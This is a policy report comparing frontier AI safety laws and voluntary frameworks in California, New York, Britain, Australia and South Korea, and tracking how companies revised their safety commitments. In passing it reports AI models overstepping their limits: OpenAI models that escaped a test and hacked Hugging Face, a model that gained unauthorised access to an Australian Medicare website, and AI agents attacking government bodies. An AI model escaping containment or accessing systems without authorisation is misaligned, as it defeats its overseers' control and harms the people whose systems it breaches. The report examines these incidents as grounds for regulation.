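Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to CSIS, the final text adopted California's revenue threshold and dropped compulsory outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and coverage of distilled models. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times California's, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness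 in China* (2025), which calls the two texts nearly identical. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has no enforcement record yet.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could still override both laws. After the Senate dropped the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, the Trump administration tried other methods. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override existing and future state laws but, as Gallagher points out, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

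An executive order generally cannot override a state law without an act of Congress. The task force could persuade a court to strike down SB 53 on other grounds, but the law remains binding until then. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the safety frameworks would become voluntary again, and companies could weaken or withdraw them without publishing a reason.

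### Why the second bill passed

SB 53 looks like good evidence that failed bills return in a weaker form that can pass. It kept SB 1047's sponsor and central duty, and became law within a year. Conditions were unusually favourable, though. The legislature had already approved a stronger bill, Wiener was still in office, and Newsom had said in his veto message that he wanted some kind of safety law.

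The working group and Anthropic's support may have mattered more to SB 53's passage than SB 1047 did. SB 53's emphasis on transparency closely follows the group's report, which legislators cited in the law's findings, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned. But he commissioned it because he had vetoed SB 1047, so the group's influence was partly a result of that bill.

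The working group's influence also cannot explain how weak the law became, because the group had supported independent evaluation and legislators removed the audit requirement three months after its report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, which fits the committee's explanation. Anthropic's support probably helped by showing that a leading developer could accept the bill, but OpenAI's opposition did not stop it. Most plausibly, the working group shaped the kind of law California passed, while industry opposition limited how much the law required.

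New York's experience suggests that a bill can be weakened without first failing. Hochul obtained through amendments much of what Newsom obtained through a veto and a second bill. In both states, the governor's veto power gave opponents a chance to narrow the law. New York is not a fully independent case, since its final text drew on California's.

A provision dropped in one state can still become law in another. Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and its law includes the mandatory outside evaluations that the other two states dropped. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois law.

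## United Kingdom: a promised law that was never introduced

Labour promised a law on frontier AI before it won the general election of July 2024, but no minister ever introduced a bill. Unlike California's legislators, who could cut down the text of SB 1047 after Newsom vetoed it, Britain's had no text to revise. In December 2026 a Labour business secretary argued that passing such a law could harm the country. The AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' permission, has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that ran it.

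### A promise that kept moving

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. PoliticsHome quoted Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's first cabinet, as saying that voluntary codes already covered frontier AI, and that Labour would put them "on a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data.

The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but its list of bills did not include one on AI. That November, Kyle said a bill would come the following year that would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

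That could have been a short bill affecting perhaps half a dozen companies. In 2025, ministers decided to wait for a "comprehensive" bill instead. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, warned that it might not appear until mid-2026. The bill was also meant to cover copyright, which tied the testing agreements, already accepted by the companies, to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. More than 100 MPs and peers called for urgent regulation of frontier AI. According to a Guardian report of September 2026, Starmer's ministers also explored compulsory testing before release, but the work lapsed in his last months in office.

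With no bill to bring back, anybody who wants to revive the plan will have to start with the drafting.

### A new prime minister and an old question

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, and his government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers had used an urgent question to press ministers on what this meant for AI funding and strategy. Responsibility for AI passed to Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. According to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026), Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI.

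Pressure for a law grew quickly. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute. Later that month, AI agents were reported to have attacked government bodies in Australia and the United States.

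This looked like a policy window, but the minister in charge didn't want to use it. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a large language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban.

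Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would not answer Onwurah's question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train most of their models abroad and sell them in Britain, so a rule that stops companies from training a dangerous model in Britain would not apply to one trained in California.

### An inspectorate without a right of entry

The institute depends on agreements that began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Developers give the institute models before release, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Each developer then decides what to do about the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

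The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It has since found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Companies are unlikely to welcome such publicity, so the institute does not seem to have kept quiet in exchange for access.

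But it has no legal power to demand a model, and its access has failed at least twice. The first time was in spring 2024, when three of the four developers that had agreed to testing had not yet given access. Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was worried about this and asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. According to Wired-Gov, a government news service, the committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

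The second failure began in September 2026, this time because the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Narayan later described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, including talks at a gathering the King hosted for AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The institute regained access after 17 days.

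Politico broke the news both times. If ministers had adopted the 2024 proposal to name developers that withhold models, the public might have heard about the gaps from the government instead. But neither naming developers nor complaints like those some British MPs made about Google's safety reporting would oblige a company to give the institute a model to test.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created four inspectors to enforce them. He argued that laws need expert institutions to support them. But the 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, and Britain has no equivalent law for its frontier AI inspectors.

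The institute therefore survived the loss of the promised bill, keeping its staff, its methods and most of its access through a change of name, a change of ruling party and the abolition of its department. But the obligation it was supposed to gain was never created, and after three years nothing had become compulsory for developers.

### The clause in the cyber bill

Ministers did legislate, but through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill was introduced in November 2025 and carried over into the next session. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

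Accounts of the amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them do their own tests and penalise those that refuse.

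Both descriptions could be accurate, because the clause gives ministers powers and leaves the details to later regulations. The bill regulates risks to essential services, so it covers frontier models only when those services depend on them. Smith gives the example of an energy company that uses an American model to help run its network. The model's developer could then count as a critical supplier, and regulators could ask it for tests or information. If the same developer sold its model only as a chatbot for students, the clause would probably not apply, however dangerous the model might be if others used it.

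Smith also objects to how late the government added the clause. It did so at the last stage for substantial changes in the Lords, which probably left only one day, 26 October, for real scrutiny. That is a fair complaint about a power of this size, though adding a measure to an existing bill is a familiar way to pass one that might struggle on its own, as members of Congress do with the annual defence act.

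The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. Even after the bill becomes law, developers will probably have no new duties under the AI clause until ministers consult the industry and write the regulations.

### Ten gaps

The Commons business committee thought much more was necessary. It began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and later questioned the institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on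 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, including the chair, Liam Byrne, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition criticism.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company. For example, the institute might find that users can get round a model's safeguards in an hour, while the company's own tests rate them as adequate. The institute could tell the company and warn ministers, but nobody in Britain would have a clear power to stop the company from going ahead.

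The committee lists ten gaps in British law. It accepts that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Byrne responds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Conditions of sale would work much better for some of these gaps than for others.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could conditions on sale in Britain close it? |
|---|---|
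| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Yes, for products sold in Britain |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Yes, before release in Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Yes, if verification is a condition of sale |
| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use | Hardly, since most of this happens abroad |
| No safety evidence required before release | Yes |
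| No mandatory incident reporting | Partly, since incidents abroad are hard to detect |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Only within Britain |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Hardly, since people can download copies published abroad |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Partly, if victims can enforce a British judgment |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Mainly for staff who work in Britain |

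The Hugging Face hack would have fallen in the least promising rows of the table because it happened during a test, before OpenAI had sold the models. A British licensing law could have made OpenAI explain the incident before its next release in Britain, but it could not have required better containment in an American data centre.

The committee suggests five approaches that would work together, rather than relying on one statute: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. This is a reasonable response to a varied problem, but it is far larger than the short bill Kyle described in 2024. If ministers tried to do all five at once, they could repeat the delay that came with the "comprehensive" bill.

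### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the case for a law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that making independent testing compulsory would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He argued that if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models", it would have rules but nobody to regulate. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates the new regulator that the committee proposes.

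One fear is that companies would stop selling their best models in Britain. A separate fear is that they would keep selling them but stop showing them to the institute first.

Losing the products would hurt Britain's cyber defences. In two government pilots, officials used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Without the products, British defenders would be using older models, while attackers elsewhere would still have the most capable ones.

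Smith cites figures from GovAI that give some idea of how likely this is. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has an AI law. Smith blames regulatory friction for the British delays, but even in the EU 89 per cent of releases arrived on time. If a British law had the same effect as all the EU's extra rules together, about four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. That would be a real drawback, but Britain would be far from cut off. The comparison may understate the risk, because the EU is a much bigger market, which gives companies more reason to put up with its rules.

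A rough calculation suggests why a company might stay in a smaller market too. Suppose a developer would make £200 million a year in profit from a model's British customers, and a compulsory test would delay the model's British release by two weeks. The delay would cost the developer about £8 million, compared with £200 million for leaving the market that year. A company might still leave if it feared that twenty other countries would copy the law, or if it had to change the model everywhere to satisfy one regulator. But a legal duty seems unlikely to drive a company out if it requires only a test that the company already allows voluntarily.

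The officials' narrower fear about the institute is more plausible. A company under a legal duty could hand over only what the law required, the finished product a week before its British release. Testers may learn more from an early version, or from one with its safeguards removed, and a company is more likely to share these with a partner than with an inspector who could use the results against it. Short and Toffel's study of American factories gives this some support, since facilities that made commitments without an explicit threat followed through more often. The study also found that inspection helped, which supports the committee.

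The record does not support the idea that having no law keeps access safe. Britain had no frontier AI law in spring 2024, when three developers had yet to give the institute access. It still had none in 2026, when US government actions led to two interruptions. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including British customers, for 19 days. In September, the White House asked companies to hold back their new models.

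This also weakens the committee's case somewhat. If, in September, British law had required testing before sale, the companies could have obeyed both governments by delaying their British releases until the American reviews were over. The institute would have seen each model before British customers did, but possibly weeks after its release in the United States, when criminals could already have been using it against British targets. A law based on conditions of sale can guarantee a test before British release, but not the early access that makes the institute most useful.

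The committee is right that voluntary access lasts only while others choose to give it, and those others now include the US government. Reynolds could reply that this is why Britain should avoid provoking Washington with its own law, and he may be right about how the administration would react. But nothing he said on 6 December showed that a law would lose Britain more access than it had already lost without one.

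The clause in his own government's cyber bill appears to give ministers powers over foreign developers, which is what he warned against, even if its scope is narrower. His warning will look well founded if companies start to withhold models from Britain when the regulations appear, but it will be much harder to use against a wider law if they comply.

### An international agreement first

The government would rather start with an international agreement. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had probably helped in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and called for a deal in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham's other principles were transparency, independent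 verification, and getting the benefits of AI while reducing its risks, though Khan pointed out that principles are not laws.

An international agreement would address Reynolds's main objection. If every large economy required tests before release, a company could not avoid them by leaving Britain, and Britain would not be an unusually difficult place to do business. The committee also wants an international convention and has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing one, but it disagrees with ministers about whether domestic law should wait.

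Waiting for a treaty is also risky, because the United States would have to agree, and its current administration prefers voluntary accords and its own discretion. A treaty would also not normally bind companies in Britain until Parliament passed an act to implement it. If the G20 reached a deal in late 2027, ministers would have less than two years to pass a bill before this Parliament has to end in the summer of 2029, and any unfinished bill would lapse at dissolution.

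## Australia and South Korea: one plan dropped, one bill revived

Like Britain's government, Australia's Labor government promised rules for advanced AI but never introduced a bill. It went further than Britain's by publishing a detailed plan for ten compulsory "guardrails" in September 2024, but dropped them in December 2025. It is now preparing a different law, after an OpenAI model broke into a government website. South Korea's AI bills lapsed when its parliament's term ended in May 2024. The next parliament passed a replacement in December 2024, three weeks after the president declared martial law.

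### Australia's ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government published two complementary documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard offered a version of these guardrails that organisations could adopt immediately. Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that organisations could adopt it whatever the level of risk.

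The two lists differed mainly in their last item. The law would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that an organisation had followed the other guardrails. In its place, the voluntary standard listed consultation with the people an organisation's systems affect, so an organisation would not have to prove that it had followed the standard.

Ministers had not decided whether to amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or write a single AI act for the whole economy. But the Australian Government wrote in its summary of the proposals that its consultations had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Ed Husic, the industry minister, said in the announcement that Australians wanted stronger protections (Australian Government, 2024).

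At least one technology industry group, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), urged ministers in a media release to put the guardrails in place before the next election (AIIA, 2024). A month later, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), AIIA again supported clear, risk-based rules, provided they left room for innovation. AIIA had a member on the expert group that advised on the proposals.

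No bill had appeared by the May 2025 election. Labor won with a larger majority, so a change of government cannot explain the plan's failure. But Husic left the cabinet, and Tim Ayres took over his portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

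In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses use AI, issued guidance to replace the voluntary standard. The table matches the items in the two documents by subject.

| Guardrail in the 2024 standard | Closest practice in the 2025 guidance | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | Decide who is accountable | Kept |
| Risk management | Measure and manage risks | Kept |
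| Data governance and protection of systems | Test and monitor | Merged |
| Testing and monitoring | Test and monitor | Kept |
| Human oversight | Maintain human control | Kept |
| Telling people when AI is involved | Share essential information | Merged |
| Letting people challenge outcomes | Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Merged |
| Sharing information along the supply chain | Share essential information | Merged |
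| Keeping records so that outsiders can check compliance | Share essential information | Merged, and outside checks no longer in the heading |
| Consulting the people affected | Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Merged |

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) says the changes condense the guardrails, remove redundant language and address developers as well as the organisations that use their systems. The guidance has a short version for beginners and a longer one for complex or higher-risk uses. In the longer version, the Centre says it has incorporated all the standard's practices, so condensing the guardrails did not necessarily remove much advice.

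The main loss was that the document no longer matched a planned law, so companies could not use it to prepare for legal duties. The record-keeping guardrail had made most sense as part of that preparation, because it called for companies to get ready for an outside check that only the law would have made compulsory. A company that follows the 2025 guidance is only following good advice. The online edition of *Guidance for AI adoption* says that readers "don't need to do everything at once".

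The loss of the law does not fully explain the rewrite. The guidance came out six weeks before the government formally dropped the guardrails, although ministers had already become less keen on regulation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption* attributes the change to industry's wish for clearer and simpler advice, and there is some evidence that companies needed it. The law firm Maddocks cites a 2025 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had put responsible practices in place. The survey covered organisations that use AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers, but it suggests that a standard closely modelled on a planned law had not been enough to change what most organisations did.

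### The National AI Plan

The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists what Australia would rely on instead of an AI act: laws on privacy, consumer protection, copyright, the workplace and online safety, and industry-specific rules. Fifteen months before the plan, the same party in government had called these frameworks unfit for purpose, but the plan calls them "robust", according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

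The two main reasons ministers gave were that they wanted Australia to attract investment in AI and that they preferred to deal with problems as they arose. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* quotes the plan's promise to respond "as our understanding of the strengths and limitations of AI evolves".

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), three legal scholars, called the decision a "major reversal", though they accepted that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's primary goal. The Greens senator David Shoebridge was harsher in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*, dismissing the claim that existing laws were adequate as "glib assurances". The government had the better argument on everyday harms, since discrimination law still applies when a lender uses an algorithm. Its argument was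 weaker on frontier models, because consumer and privacy laws were not written to make developers test models for hacking ability.

Under the plan, the Australian AI Safety Institute would respond to new risks. Ministers had announced the institute a week earlier in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It had A$29.9 million and was slow to start. It was still recruiting in March 2026, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026). By then the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts. The institute had a general manager by July, as the legal scholar Henry Fraser (2026) noted.

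The institute studies frontier models with help from Australia's cyber intelligence agency and its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. The plan's safety chapter, the department's *Keep Australians safe*, gives the institute the job of advising ministers and existing regulators. But if no regulator is responsible for frontier models, nobody has to act on that advice.

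### How mandatory rules came back

The government changed direction again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory Australian standards for AI. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) treats this as a departure from the December plan. A new office in the prime minister's department began designing the standards on 15 July. The standards were mostly about subjects other than frontier AI safety. PM&C's *Office of AI* names energy and water use at large data centres, and copyright. A separate list of safety priorities that month covered online services, privacy, workplaces, consumers and the government's own automated decisions.

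Frontier safety first appeared in September, in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on data centres and AI training. The paper's proposed conditions for frontier training include incident reporting, according to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026). The journalist cmwlsn, in the newsletter *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026), called this a pleasant surprise because experts had long asked for such rules and the government had barely mentioned them.

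That month OpenAI also told the government that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had taken three months to report the breach and then emailed a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). Albanese ordered a rapid review. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator that could impose heavy penalties.

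Under the November plan, frontier AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change

These duties cover less of the economy than the 2024 guardrails but require more of frontier developers. Most businesses that use AI for hiring or lending would have no new obligations. The list has no equivalent of the guardrails on human oversight and on letting people challenge decisions. It does restore outside assessment, which the voluntary standard left out. The duties resemble California's SB 53 in combining published frameworks with incident reports, but SB 53 does not require independent assessment.

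The most important change since September may be which companies the rules cover. A condition on training in Australia binds only developers that train there, and few do. The November duties would apply to all frontier companies operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). If a developer trained a model in Texas, sold it in Sydney and then discovered that the model had broken into an Australian database, only the November duties would require the company to report the breach.

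Enforcing this against foreign companies will be difficult. Anna-Maria Arabia, who runs the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier supply chain, and that copyright rules were the main obstacle to training models in Australia. Her point about bargaining power is reasonable, but companies with Australian customers already have business there to lose. OpenAI has said it will work with the government on the legislation.

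The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* expects Parliament to legislate the standards in early 2027. Until then the duties are only a promise, and the government has already abandoned an earlier set. The politics are better this time because the prime minister is sponsoring the plan and can point to a specific breach. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the political will arrived in the same few months. A proposal was also partly ready, though officials seem to have started from their work on data centres. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* describes the new standards as building on its expectations for data centres and does not present them as a revival of the guardrails.

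### South Korea's second attempt

South Korea's National Assembly had been working on AI bills since 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven of them into one, which would have promoted the industry and set some rules for high-risk uses. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected to the bill's principle of allowing new technology first and regulating it later. The bill never got through the full committee and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, eight days after the government co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments.

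Ahn Cheol-soo of the governing People Power Party filed a new AI bill on 31 May, the second day of the new term, and in June all 108 of the party's Assembly members co-sponsored another. Members of the opposition Democratic Party filed their own. The science and technology committee combined 19 bills into one, which it approved on 26 November. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

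South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the industry, with provisions on research, data, data centres and small companies. It also gives a legal basis to the country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. They have extra duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

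The act sets a threshold for the largest models based on the computing used in training, and leaves the figure to a government decree. The decree set this at 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 53, and added tests of how advanced a model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. A developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

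The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), roughly one-fiftieth of SB 53's maximum. If a developer neglects its risk assessment, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a frontier developer, the order would matter more than the fine because the order could interrupt sales.

The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before any fines, during which it would investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The act's first year will therefore provide almost no evidence about enforcement. Officials said at the start that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met every test for the largest category, although developers have since trained much more capable ones. Smaller companies were mostly unprepared. When the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before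 the act took effect, only 2 per cent had a proper compliance plan.

### Martial law and the policy window

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, a week after the committee approved the AI bill. Members of the Assembly pushed past soldiers to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it before morning. They impeached him on 14 December, passed the AI act on the 26th, and impeached the acting president the next day.

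South Korea's case seems to contradict the idea that political turmoil closes policy windows. A month after Yoon declared martial law, a much milder crisis, Trudeau's resignation, ended Canada's AI bill. The difference is largely constitutional. Trudeau could have Parliament prorogued, whereas a South Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly, which decides what to vote on. But Yoon's decree did try to ban the Assembly's activities, so the AI bill would have stopped too if martial law had lasted.

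The timing also helped, because by 3 December the committee had already merged the bills and settled the disputes between the parties, leaving a legal review and a final vote. If Yoon had declared martial law in September, the committee might well have put the AI bills aside for months. The bill was also one of the few things the parties agreed on, and passing it weakened neither side in the fight over the presidency.

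Political turmoil seems to threaten a bill most when the politicians caught up in it control the legislative timetable, or when the bill still needs a lot of work. Canada's bill had both problems. The Korean case alone cannot prove this pattern, but it shows that a bill can still pass during a crisis if the legislature keeps sitting.

### Why one law came back sooner

| | Australia, 2024–25 | South Korea, 2024 |
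|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | One minister, who lost his post | Members of both main parties |
| Cross-party support | Never tested by a vote | 260 votes to 1 |
| Industry | One trade body urged quick adoption, while ministers worried about deterring investment | Broadly wanted a law that promoted AI, but complained about vague duties |
| Ready text | Ten guardrails and three ways to legislate, but no bill | A merged bill from the previous Assembly and 19 new ones |

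The most important difference seems to be who sponsored the proposals. Australia's plan depended on a cabinet that could drop it without a vote, and the plan's main advocate lost his job. In South Korea, any of dozens of members could have kept the issue before parliament. It also mattered that members had already done most of the drafting, so the committee could combine their bills. Australia's guardrails were detailed enough for companies to follow, but they still needed more drafting before parliament could pass them as law.

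The near-unanimous Korean vote is limited evidence of support for safety rules, because members were also voting for subsidies and research. In 2025, a Democratic member proposed postponing the regulatory duties by three years. An Australian bill containing only guardrails would have been a harder test of support.

Voluntary commitments also played very different roles in the two countries. In South Korea, they had to fill the gap after the old bills lapsed, which lasted about seven months until a new law passed and 20 months until its duties took effect. Naver and Samsung, which had signed the Seoul commitments, knew roughly what the law would say for most of those 20 months. But companies can't be fined until at least January 2027, about 32 months after the old bills lapsed, so whether the gap was short depends on which date is used as its end.

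Australia's standard had no set date when a law would take over. It began as preparation for a law and became general advice for businesses, with most of its content intact. In 2026 the government decided that it needed binding rules after all, after a frontier developer had waited three months to report a breach. Neither the standard nor its successor had given the developer a deadline for reporting it.

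## The companies' own safety frameworks, with and without a law behind them

South Korea's law took effect 20 months after the Seoul summit. For much of the time since the summit, most of the companies that signed its commitments have had only their own safety frameworks to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all loosened some duties in their frameworks and tightened others. They tended to loosen duties when their models approached a threshold or rivals were catching up. These events match the dates of the changes better than the failure of any particular bill does.

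### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists large American developers such as Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI in France, two organisations in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu in Asia. The British government added more names to the official list on 7 February 2025, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

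Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company decided how strict its own thresholds would be.

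At most eleven of the 20 signatories published a complete framework by the deadline. According to Williams and Freund, only twelve companies had a framework by early 2026, so at least eight signatories still had none a year after Paris. One of the twelve was xAI, whose February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that it published a fuller version six months late.

### The main revisions

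The table classifies each change by whether the new text requires more or less of the company.

| Date | Company | Old duty | New duty | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full evaluations at least every three months | At least every six months | Weaker |
| February 2025 | Google | Apply its own safety protocols | May take account of whether other developers adopt similar ones | Weaker |
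| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release a model only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Unclear |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No clause on lowering safeguards to match a rival | May lower them under three conditions | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Track models' powers of persuasion | Deal with persuasion outside the framework | Weaker |
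| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protect models from theft by most insiders | No duty to protect against sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| August 2025 | xAI | Mostly placeholders | No release of a model that lies in over half of a set of tests | Stronger |
| September 2025 | Google | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if protections are inadequate | Delay promised only in two situations | Weaker |
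| February 2026 | Anthropic | Report on individual models | Also report on overall risk every three to six months | Stronger |

### Anthropic's path away from the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. But Anthropic had already broadened the escape clause. In 2023 it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer nearly causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

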